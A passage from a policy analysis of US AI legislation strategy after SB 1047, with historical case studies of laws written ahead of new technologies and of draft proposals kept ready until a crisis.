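The other drawback was that opponents got organised. Critics of SB 1047 kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, since they now knew each other and which arguments worked. Leicht thought support from groups such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made matters worse, because it was easy to portray them as wanting to slow AI down for their own reasons. Leicht would have put more of the effort into building government institutions.

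The argument depends on Leicht's explicit assumption that AI will become dangerous gradually, with visible warnings along the way. If it could go from harmless to catastrophic in one jump, the window after ChatGPT might have been the only one, and advocates should have pushed harder.

SB 53 is a good test because it came from the same senator and the same governor had to sign it. On balance, the defeat of SB 1047 seems to have helped SB 53. The veto led to the expert report, which provided much of SB 53's content and gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign. Wiener had also already heard the main objections. The companies' positions had changed too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, but Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the laws it had supported.

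SB 53 passed, but it was a weaker law than SB 1047. If Wiener had started with a plain transparency bill, it might have passed in 2024 and put the same rules in force a year earlier. But SB 53 may have looked moderate only in comparison with SB 1047. One pair of bills isn't enough evidence to tell which is true.

Leicht's prediction about organised opponents fits Washington better than California. The opponents tried to stop state laws through two bills in Congress and an executive order, and put money into elections through Leading the Future. But AI companies were also becoming far richer in these years and had more to lose from regulation, so they would probably have organised even without SB 1047. The opponents also did not win easily, as the 99 to 1 vote against them shows.

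The evidence on credibility is mixed too. Johnson and Trump were still dismissing the warnings in September 2026, and years of alarming predictions may have made that easier. Yet Mythos changed the tone of officials in the same administration within a few months, so lost credibility seems recoverable when the evidence is good enough. The change in tone also supports another of Leicht's points, that AI would cause enough trouble before it became seriously dangerous to get politicians' attention without much help from advocates.

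The early push did not prevent later laws, at least modest ones in states where its supporters were strong. But Leicht's claim was about comprehensive legislation by about 2028, and no such law exists yet. If the new Congress passes one, the claim will look much weaker.

### Researchers and advocates

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, drew the opposite lesson from the same years. In a 2025 series of forum posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, called this ratio backwards, and urged funders to shift resources to advocacy immediately.

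The estimate comes from a count of people at US organisations that favour some kind of AI governance, sorted by the job titles on their websites. The count was about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. The argument from this ratio is that research helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. A study that improves every meeting by a tenth is worth far more to a team that holds a thousand meetings a year than to one that holds ten.

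This reasoning is sound within its limits, but the count is rough because job titles are a poor guide to what people do. A "fellow" who briefs congressional staff every week, for example, counts as a researcher. The list of names is private, so nobody can easily check it. The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that researchers' work reaches politicians only through advocates. In California it reached them more directly, because the governor vetoed a bill and then asked academics what he should sign instead.

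Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer. The opening post of the series was partly an appeal for donations, and the group lost its funding. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and people who raise money for research have a similar incentive to conclude that more research is needed.

Green-Lowe and Leicht disagree mainly about how much time is left. Green-Lowe thinks abstract research has largely served its purpose of founding the field and that further delay could be fatal. On that view, it makes little sense to save credibility for a later window. Leicht expects several more windows and therefore wants to use credibility carefully.

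By 2026 some advocates were making a broader version of Green-Lowe's case, that political will is the bottleneck. They argued that AI companies already neglect well-known safety measures, so a longer list won't help. They also said that few senior officials have ever had a serious conversation about the worst risks, and that one meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so officials need to hear the same message many times from people who don't work together. These advocates were sceptical of waiting for a crisis, because officials who haven't thought about a danger beforehand may not recognise the warning when it comes.

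The events of September 2026 partly bear this out. Congress had plenty of bill text, but Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. A fourth or fifth model law would have changed nothing that month. But twenty more advocates probably wouldn't have changed much either, because the Speaker and the president were both opposed. The politics shifted because of a new model, warnings from the companies' own staff, and an election. Advocates can't produce such events on demand, but they can prepare people to respond to them and sometimes encourage insiders to speak up.

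It is also hard to count researchers and advocates separately when they do what Kingdon called softening up, which is both research and advocacy. The expert report that led to SB 53 is an example, and its writers would be hard to place on either side of the ratio.

### When is the evidence good enough?

Anthropic's position changed over the same period. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why the company supported only transparency laws at first. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help someone build biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real danger.

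Amodei says that when a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, and some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Such a list is harder to correct in law than in a company's own policy, because legislatures seldom revise laws. Transparency rules had option value because they produced information that legislators could use to write better laws later.

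By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time to stop waiting, and his essay proposes treating the most advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei thought that clear evidence and public anger about unregulated AI had together created a "window of opportunity".

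Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and said critics would probably accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Less than six months later, there were three bills that would give the government the power to block models. This mostly fits Kingdon's view that major proposals need years to gain acceptance, because the idea wasn't new. OpenAI had argued for licensing in 2023, specialists had disputed it ever since, and Mythos made it respectable again.

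The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still favours light rules. Juan Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, wrote ten days after the midterms that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that any bill has to survive a possible veto from an administration that doesn't. Londono thinks this leaves room for modest rules that address the main concerns. The vote count supports at least part of this, since Democrats can't pass much without some Republicans. Companies also have a reason to bargain, because the state laws remain if Congress does nothing.

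Earlier in the year Londono had warned that a government which tightens its rules after each advance in AI will tighten them again, more harshly, when the next model arrives. Amodei wants something close to this, with rules for the dangers that exist now and the means to respond faster as new ones appear. Londono thinks such a policy could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. Amodei thinks it is the only way to avoid both a useless early law and a late one. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival, and Cato generally favours less regulation in any industry.

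### Scoring a forecast

In January 2026 Leicht predicted that Congress would be deadlocked until the midterms. A short policy window would open when the new Congress sat in January 2027, because few members would still be content to do nothing. It would start to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would begin campaigning on AI and would rather leave the issue unresolved than settle it. Leicht therefore advised spending 2026 preparing.

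Leicht correctly predicted the deadlock but was less accurate about its cause. The forecast was that Democrats would hold out for better terms in the next Congress. Some Democrats did object to preemption, but in the end the Republican leadership refused to act, while Trahan, a Democrat, had co-written a bill that conceded three years of preemption.

The forecast was also wrong to expect little policy outside Congress except lawsuits over the December order. The administration reversed its attitude after Mythos, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Illinois passed a law, and California's legislature sent several more bills to the governor. A group that strictly followed the forecast and spent 2026 only preparing for Congress would have been absent where officials were making decisions.

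It is too early to say whether the window after the midterms will open as predicted, though the bills of early December suggest it will. Leicht repeated the prediction in an August interview with ChinaTalk, saying that politicians couldn't go into another election having done nothing about AI. Leicht expected a bargain that might include broad preemption, and advised advocates to attach safety measures to popular subjects such as child protection because bills about advanced AI alone rarely succeed. But all three bills deal with advanced AI directly and leave stronger state laws in place, though bargaining with Republicans could still change both. Leicht also thought Trump would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance as a presidential candidate. Londono, however, treats a veto as a real obstacle.

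The window may also close sooner than late 2027. A month after the midterms, Transformer published a series on AI in the 2028 presidential election, in which members of Congress from both parties wrote about how their side should campaign on it. Trahan argued in her article that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards, so at least one sponsor would rather pass a law than save the issue for the campaign.

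If Leicht's dates are right, Congress has about ten months to act. If it took nearly that long and passed the SAFE AI Act in November 2027, most of the act's measures would start in May 2029, four months into the next president's term.

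## How have laws written ahead of a technology fared?

The SAFE AI Act would mostly apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet. Legislators have written rules this early for other technologies, some of them about 40 years ago. Five well-known cases come from embryo research, genetic engineering, deep-sea mining, private spaceflight and email. Because these cases were hand-picked, they can show how early rules go right or wrong, but not how often.

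### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, was born in 1978. IVF left clinics with spare embryos that scientists wanted to study, and the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made that the law in 1990. A US advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, 14 days seemed like more than enough time.

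The limit was a compromise between people who thought human life deserved full protection from fertilisation and people who would have allowed research for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). The committee considered limits of 5 and 11 days. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, suggested the 14th day because the primitive streak, a precursor of the brain and spinal cord, appears at about that time. An embryo also loses the ability to split into twins around this stage. To rule out pain, the committee took the start of neural development, at about 17 days, and subtracted a few days to be safe (Chan, 2018, *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*).

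Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number: "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as present by the end of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm. An inspector can therefore check compliance from dated records, without examining the embryo.

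The committee didn't have to forecast when scientists would reach the 14-day limit. In 1984 they couldn't keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week, so Chan calls the limit "largely theoretical" then. This probably made it easier for scientists to accept, although three committee members opposed all embryo research and refused to endorse the recommendation. In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopped because of the rule. Nothing had really tested the rule in the 32 years between the report and those experiments, though Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls it "remarkable in standing the test of time".

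In 2024 the UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, proposed extending the limit on embryo research to 28 days, with researchers applying case by case, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). Parliament would have to change both the number of days in the law and the wording about the primitive streak. Some opponents reject all embryo research, while others think scientists should first learn more from the days already allowed.

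It is hard to say how much research the limit has prevented since 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, said in June 2026 that scientists were destroying embryos on day 14 because of the law, not technical limits. But the council's 2025 briefing, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, found no study that had gone past day 14, even in countries that might allow it, and noted that embryos kept for 12 or 13 days had not developed entirely normally. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours extending the limit, says the rule also deters researchers from projects that would only approach 14 days.

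The rule also has a gap, because scientists can now grow structures that resemble embryos from stem cells, without fertilising an egg. The Theunissen Lab's *3D-cultured blastoids model human embryogenesis from pre-implantation to early gastrulation stages* (2023) describes models that the lab kept for 21 days. In July 2026, Huairou Science City's *Cell Breakthrough* (2026) reported models with the beginnings of a neural tube and a heart, and advertised them as a research platform "free from ethical constraints". Chan points out that such models have no day zero to count from. In the UK they fall outside the Act, and researchers follow only a voluntary code. The Nuffield Council doesn't want the law to treat them as embryos, because a similar interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia.

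### A definition in the same Act

The 1990 Act also contained a definition that went out of date much sooner. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. This process puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg without one, and involves no fertilisation. In 2001 the Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that cloned human embryos were therefore outside the Act. A High Court judge agreed, and within weeks Parliament rushed through a separate ban on reproductive cloning.

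Higher courts then ruled that the definition did cover cloned embryos. In Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, the legal scholar Emily Jackson explains that the judges read the words about fertilisation as setting the time at which the law begins to protect an embryo. They did not think Parliament meant to distinguish embryos by how scientists made them, since it hadn't occurred to anyone in 1990 that an embryo could be made without fertilisation.

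*Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, a reply published by the same charity, calls that last claim "complete rubbish", because the Warnock report had discussed nuclear replacement in 1984. The critic has a point, since the 1990 Act itself prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which shows that Parliament had thought about one form of cloning. But the wording it chose did not clearly cover the form that was later developed. Parliament has since removed the reference to fertilisation, and the Act now covers "a live human embryo".

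### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier and prohibited a few kinds. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, notes that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and that most industries decided to comply voluntarily.

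These rules were only slightly ahead of the technology, since the experiments had already begun. Scientists could hardly measure the risk without doing the research they were worried about. As they learned more, the laboratory dangers looked much smaller than they had feared.

NIH could change its 1976 guidelines without asking Congress, but the first official revision did not take effect until January 1979. The guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to loosen a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Members of Congress and some cities were also considering their own rules, which may have made officials more cautious. After 1979 NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

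The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most, but it also took up a great deal of senior officials' attention. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, the country's largest medical research agency, estimated that mediating the controversy took a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978. Even rules that are easy to revise take up the time of the officials who revise them.

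The NIH guidelines suited laboratories better than farms. The 1976 version banned the release of modified organisms into the environment. NIH later allowed exceptions and approved a field test of bacteria intended to protect crops from frost. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly examined its environmental effects. The test did not take place until 1987.

### Mining the deep seabed

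Parts of the ocean floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1970s many governments and mining companies expected to start collecting them soon, so the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea included detailed rules for an industry that did not exist. It declared the seabed outside national waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage the minerals. It also limited production to protect countries with mines on land, and could force companies to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise.

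The United States and several other industrial countries objected to these terms. Metal prices also fell, and nobody started mining. In July 1994, 12 years after the original economic terms were set and a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a new agreement that dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology.

Commercial mining under the Authority has not begun. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes it as "an activity never undertaken before". The Authority has had rules for exploration for years but has not finished the rules for extraction. Under the 1994 agreement, a country that wants to mine can ask the Authority to finish those rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, and the Authority missed the deadline.

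The International Seabed Authority (2026) reported continued progress on the draft in the year to March 2026, but that month's negotiations ended without agreement. Global Mining Review's *Why 2026 will decide who governs the seabed* (2026) counted more than 30 countries that wanted a moratorium or pause. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had stressed the importance of finishing by the end of 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*, but delegates delayed the rules again in July. The Authority also has no rules for sharing the profits among countries, and legal experts quoted in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* say it can't lawfully approve mining until it has them.

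Meanwhile, a much simpler law has become important. In 1980, while the treaty was still being negotiated, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets a US agency license mining in international waters. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC, a mining company, has applied for permits under this act. TMC already holds exploration contracts from the Authority for many of the areas. When the Authority began investigating whether TMC was still meeting its obligations, two TMC subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. The US had not decided on the applications by July 2026, and lawyers disagree about whether the permits would be legal under international law.

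The treaty may not have delayed mining for most of this time, because few companies would have made money from nodules. The greater harm may come now, when a company that is ready to mine can bypass an international system whose rules are still incomplete. However, governments have had 40 years to learn about the seabed before anyone started mining it.

### A learning period for spaceflight

In 2004 a private craft, SpaceShipOne, carried a pilot to the edge of space, and companies hoped to sell tickets soon. Congress responded by barring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from regulating the safety of people on board private spacecraft, with some exceptions, such as after a serious accident. GAO, Congress's audit office, says that lawmakers wanted to limit the burden on an emerging industry. The FAA still had to protect people on the ground, and companies had to warn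 passengers that the government had not certified the craft as safe.

The ban became known as the "learning period" because it was meant to let companies gain experience before the government wrote rules. It was due to end in 2012. The industry grew slowly, and Congress extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

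By 2023 the FAA thought it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Major industry groups disagreed and asked for more time. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* calls for at least eight more years, and for keeping the system of warnings indefinitely. Eight years seems never to have been a real estimate of how long learning would take, since nobody had said what the industry had to learn before the ban could end.

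As of May 2025, no passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). One crew member died in 2014 on a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. There have been too few flights for the passenger record to show much about safety. GAO's figures add up to 38 US commercial operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023. Even if one operation in a hundred killed someone, the chance of 38 operations without a death would be about two-thirds.

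Passengers could also wait a long time for protection after the ban ends. The FAA estimated in 2023 that a final rule would take about five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). If the agency can't propose a rule before 2028, it might not have a final one until 2033. It has tried to shorten the wait by setting up a committee with industry and recruiting staff while the ban is still in force. This is sensible preparation, but GAO found that the agency was having trouble hiring.

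The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would have been a similar pause. The history of the spaceflight ban suggests that it might easily have been extended to twenty years.

### The 180-day rule for email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required investigators to get a search warrant for stored emails up to 180 days old. For older ones, they could use a subpoena or another court order, both easier to get than a warrant. Few people used email at the time, and storage was expensive. Users normally downloaded their messages, so one left on a provider's computer for half a year looked abandoned.

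The law's drafters meant it to accommodate changes in technology, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law*. But they wrote it on the assumption that storage was expensive. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with so much free space that most people no longer had to delete anything, so an old message became as likely to be private as a new one. Fortune (2016) called the 180-day distinction "totally outmoded".

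By then hardly anyone defended it. A Justice Department official, Elana Tyrangiel, told the House in 2013 that there was "no principled basis" for treating older email differently. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age. ZwillGen (2017) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate over amendments that its supporters wouldn't accept. The House passed it again in 2017 and included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2018, but the warrant requirement still didn't become law. Members of Congress introduced another version, U.S. Congress' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), in May 2026.

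Users have lost less privacy than the text of the law suggests. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. That court covers only four states, but the large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. Users therefore rely partly on company policy for a protection that every voting member of the House once supported. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) describes the 1986 rules as "frozen in time" and proposes a single warrant requirement for all stored content.

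### Why some rules lasted longer than others

How long a rule "fitted" is a matter of judgment. Each period below runs from the rule's creation until its main assumption stopped holding. For the 14-day limit, the period starts with the Warnock report.

| Rule | How long it fitted | How people changed it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit | About 32 years | Parliament has kept the limit | Possibly some research since 2016 |
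| Definition of an embryo | About 6 years | Courts reinterpreted it, then Parliament amended it | Lawsuits and an emergency law |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Under 3 years in their first form | NIH revised them | Up to 2 or 3 years of research, and much official time |
| 1982 terms for seabed mining | Never applied | Governments made a new agreement | 12 years of dispute with industrial countries |
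| Ban on spaceflight safety rules | Disputed, but the FAA wanted to move on by 2023 | Congress kept extending it | No federal safety standards for passengers |
| 180-day email rule | About 18 years | Courts and companies worked around it | Weaker and less certain privacy |

None of these rules owed its survival to a correct forecast of the technology. The seabed treaty's negotiators were wrong by decades about when mining would start. The Warnock committee made no such forecast, and its rule has done best, mainly because it set the limit at about twice what scientists could then achieve. That margin lasted because embryo culture improved slowly. In a field where the quantity being limited doubles every year, a limit set at twice the current level would be reached in one year.

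A long lead time didn't always make agreement easier. Few scientists in 1984 had a project that the 14-day limit on embryo research would stop, which made the limit easier to accept. But because seabed mining had no industry yet, governments were free to argue over enormous profits they could only imagine, and they wrote terms that the countries most able to mine wouldn't accept.

These cases give some support to the conclusion people often draw from them, that a law should state a principle and leave out the technical details. The 1994 revision kept the principle that the seabed belongs to everyone but dropped the production limits. However, that principle has still not produced any rules for sharing the money, and the 14-day limit, the most durable of these rules, is very specific. Chan thinks that having an agreed limit backed by serious penalties mattered more than exactly where it fell.

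How well a rule lasts seems to depend more on what it measures than on how general it is. The 14-day limit measures the embryo's development, which was the moral concern. The same Act defined an embryo by fertilisation, which was only the usual way of making one. The email rule used a message's age to judge whether its owner still wanted it, and age stopped being a good guide once storage became cheap. A compute threshold for AI looks more like the email rule than the 14-day limit, because training compute is easy to count but is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

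Easy revision clearly helped with recombinant DNA, where a poor first version of the rules lasted less than three years. Part of the 1990 Act was also easy to revise. According to the Nuffield Council's briefing, in 2001 the government used regulations to change the list of purposes for which scientists could study embryos, without needing a new Act. But the same flexibility lets officials weaken a rule, and NIH was both funding recombinant DNA research and regulating it.

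The formal difficulty of changing a rule does not predict very well whether anyone will change it. Rewriting a treaty is harder than amending a statute, but governments rewrote the seabed treaty because important countries would otherwise have stayed out. Congress could have fixed the email rule with an ordinary law, but failed to pass one despite a unanimous House vote. It extended the spaceflight ban through a defence bill, although an earlier attempt to pass the email reform that way had failed.

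The spaceflight ban would have expired if Congress had done nothing, so its supporters had a deadline and a reason to lobby. The email rule stayed in force without any action from Congress, so senators who disagreed about the details could put off a decision for another year. An expiry date can therefore get legislators to act, although in the spaceflight case they mostly postponed the question.

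Larger studies of how long laws last don't settle which explanation is right. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that how soon Congress amended major US laws depended partly on the politics when they passed, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that changes in party control helped explain which federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 survived. Neither study separates out laws written ahead of a technology, so neither gives a success rate for them.

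Even if someone did count such laws, how long a law lasted before it was first amended would be a misleading measure of its success. By that measure, the 180-day rule would look excellent after 40 years, and the recombinant DNA guidelines would look like a failure because officials corrected them as they learned more.

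## What becomes of plans kept ready for an event with no date?

The 14-day limit on embryo research became law long before scientists could grow embryos for that long. Most plans for the future don't become law in advance. Someone writes a bill or a contingency plan and keeps it ready for an event that nobody can date. Kingdon's theory explains why it helps to have a proposal before a policy window opens, but not how useful the proposal will still be by then or how much of it politicians will use.

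### Three proposals that waited for a crisis

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the US drug industry, mainly because of its prices. The hearings showed that for almost a decade, different manufacturers had charged the same price for many antibiotics, $5.10 for sixteen tablets. Few members of Congress were interested in Kefauver's bill, which would have controlled prices and made companies prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their drugs worked.

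Thalidomide, a sedative, had meanwhile caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had not approved it, but while the application was pending, the company Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. About 20,000 patients received them, including at least 207 pregnant women. In July 1962 Kefauver, whose bill was losing momentum, told the press about the drug. Congress passed the bill that October.

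Congress dropped the price controls, as the FDA history *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes, but it kept the requirement to prove that drugs work and added new rules, including one on the consent of patients in drug trials. The law didn't match the crisis very well. Thalidomide was a safety problem, and the FDA had kept it off the market with powers it already had. Proof that the drug worked would not have made it safer for pregnant women, but the bill that happened to be pending included that requirement.

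The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also contained old proposals. Officials had asked for many of its electronic surveillance powers before the attacks of 11 September, and critics had objected, according to *USA Patriot Act* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed much of the act. The administration had a bill ready in about a week, and Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress one more week to pass it unchanged. President Bush signed the final version on 26 October. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another civil liberties group, posted an analysis of the bill by the Department of Justice (2001) and argued that anything so detailed must have come from an old "wish list". This is an inference, but EPIC's account of the earlier proposals makes it plausible.

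A more careful text was also available. Investigators use "pen registers" to record the numbers a person calls, and officials wanted to extend them to the internet. Swire (2001), in *Administration Wiretap Proposal Hits the Right Issues But Goes Too Far*, described how a House committee adopted much of what the administration wanted. A year earlier, as Swire later told that committee, its members had almost unanimously backed a bill that required investigators to support a request with facts. Congress ran out of time to pass it. Under the 2001 act, a government lawyer only had to certify that the information was relevant to an investigation, and the judge then had to approve the request.

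Congress did win some concessions. One of the Senate's negotiators said in the Congressional Record that the bill now had important checks missing from Ashcroft's draft, but admitted giving way on other points for the sake of national unity. Congress also left out some proposals that had little to do with the attacks, such as measures against internet gambling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) records. It set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. But the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2005) lists section 216 among the exceptions, so the pen register power, which had lost its safeguard, was permanent.

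The third proposal came from Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, who wanted a federal commission to check the safety of mortgages, credit cards and other financial products. She first shared the idea with a research group at the Tobin Project, then published it in 2007 in *Unsafe at Any Rate*. Warren wrote that lenders could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting a family on the street, though no shop could sell a toaster with the same chance of burning the house down. The financial crisis came a year later. *Protect Financial Consumers* (Warren and Tyagi, 2008) repeated the toaster comparison, and by 2009 both chambers of Congress had bills and the Obama administration had its own version. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010.

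Elizabeth Warren had asked for an independent commission. Congress instead put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve, gave it a single director and exempted most car dealers. Having a single director mattered because in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump told the staff to stop nearly all their work. A commission might not have been much safer, since Trump also dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission that year, and Warren had based her proposal on that agency.

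A draft seems worth having even if politicians will keep only parts of it. Anyone who writes one should probably decide in advance which parts they could give up, because they may have only days to bargain. Sometimes there is more time. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed, so someone with no draft in September 2008 would still have had time to write one.

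### How often old bills end up in new laws

These three proposals are famous because they worked, so they can't show how often a waiting bill is useful. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) come closer to measuring this in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*. They collected every version of the 11,081 bills that members of Congress introduced in 2009 and 2010, divided them into 119,704 sections, and searched for sections of different bills that shared text.

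The method comes from genetics, where it is used to find similar stretches of DNA. The program starts from a run of ten words that two sections share and works outwards. It adds points when the next character matches and subtracts them when it doesn't, so it can recognise a lightly edited passage. The researchers also read 3,400 of the matches to see which ones contained the same policy idea, meaning a rule about what someone may or must do. Only about 16 percent did. Many of the rest were standard phrases that appear in all sorts of bills. The researchers used these judgments to set a minimum score and filter out the standard phrases.

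One test of the method used the Affordable Care Act, the health reform often called Obamacare. The bill that became the act was originally six pages on mortgage help for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced its contents with 906 pages on health care. Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched text in 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

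One of them was Charles Grassley, who had been interested in nursing homes since the 1990s. His bill on the subject never passed by itself, but parts of it went into the act, and the Democrats left them there after he came out against the reform. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* calls such bills "hitchhikers" and suggests that they benefit from being hard to notice, because other members are then more likely to judge them on their merits. This is encouraging for a small group with a technical proposal and no hope of a law of its own.

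Across the whole Congress, the researchers found 2,474 shared ideas linking 779 bills to 136 laws. Those 779 were roughly 7 percent of the bills introduced, while about 3.5 percent became law in their own right. Including bills whose ideas passed inside other laws might therefore triple the estimated chance that a bill has some effect, but the program detected no contribution from most bills.

Even these figures may be too generous. In the first test, about a third of the matches the program accepted were false, and the researchers still worried about this after improving the filter. Matching text also can't prove that one bill influenced another, because the other bill's sponsor may have copied an early version of the law. Because the study covers only two years, it can't show how long a draft stays useful. Grassley's example suggests that an idea can last a decade if its sponsor keeps reintroducing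 it.

### The UK's influenza strategy

A contingency plan is harder to judge than a bill because nobody votes on it and it may go untested for years. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Its only UK-wide pandemic plan was an influenza strategy from November 2011, written by the health department after the swine flu outbreak. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for the strategy, but nobody updated it.

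The official inquiry into Covid-19 said the plan was "virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic", as quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. In the inquiry's first report, its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, set out what had gone wrong (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*).

The plan assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those would die if there was no effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. Its stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. When officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale. The plan contained little on how to prevent them, and it assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did.

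It also covered only influenza, although officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases. A separate health service programme dealt with rare, very dangerous infections, and its staff routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Nobody had connected the two, so Britain had no plan to trace contacts on the scale that Covid-19 required. Britain had no economic plan either. George Osborne, a former chancellor, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

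Most of these faults were already in the plan in 2011, so its age doesn't fully explain them. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, blamed a "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had been in charge of the plan for 18 months by then and had reasons to blame the doctrine, but he also testified that the government had deliberately reaffirmed a central part of it, the preference for voluntary advice over legal restrictions, as recently as 2017. A routine update might have changed the figures without changing the main assumptions.

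Exercises might have exposed the problem, but none had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Hallett wants the government to test a new strategy at least every three years. That should help if the exercise designers can choose a disease the plan wasn't written for.

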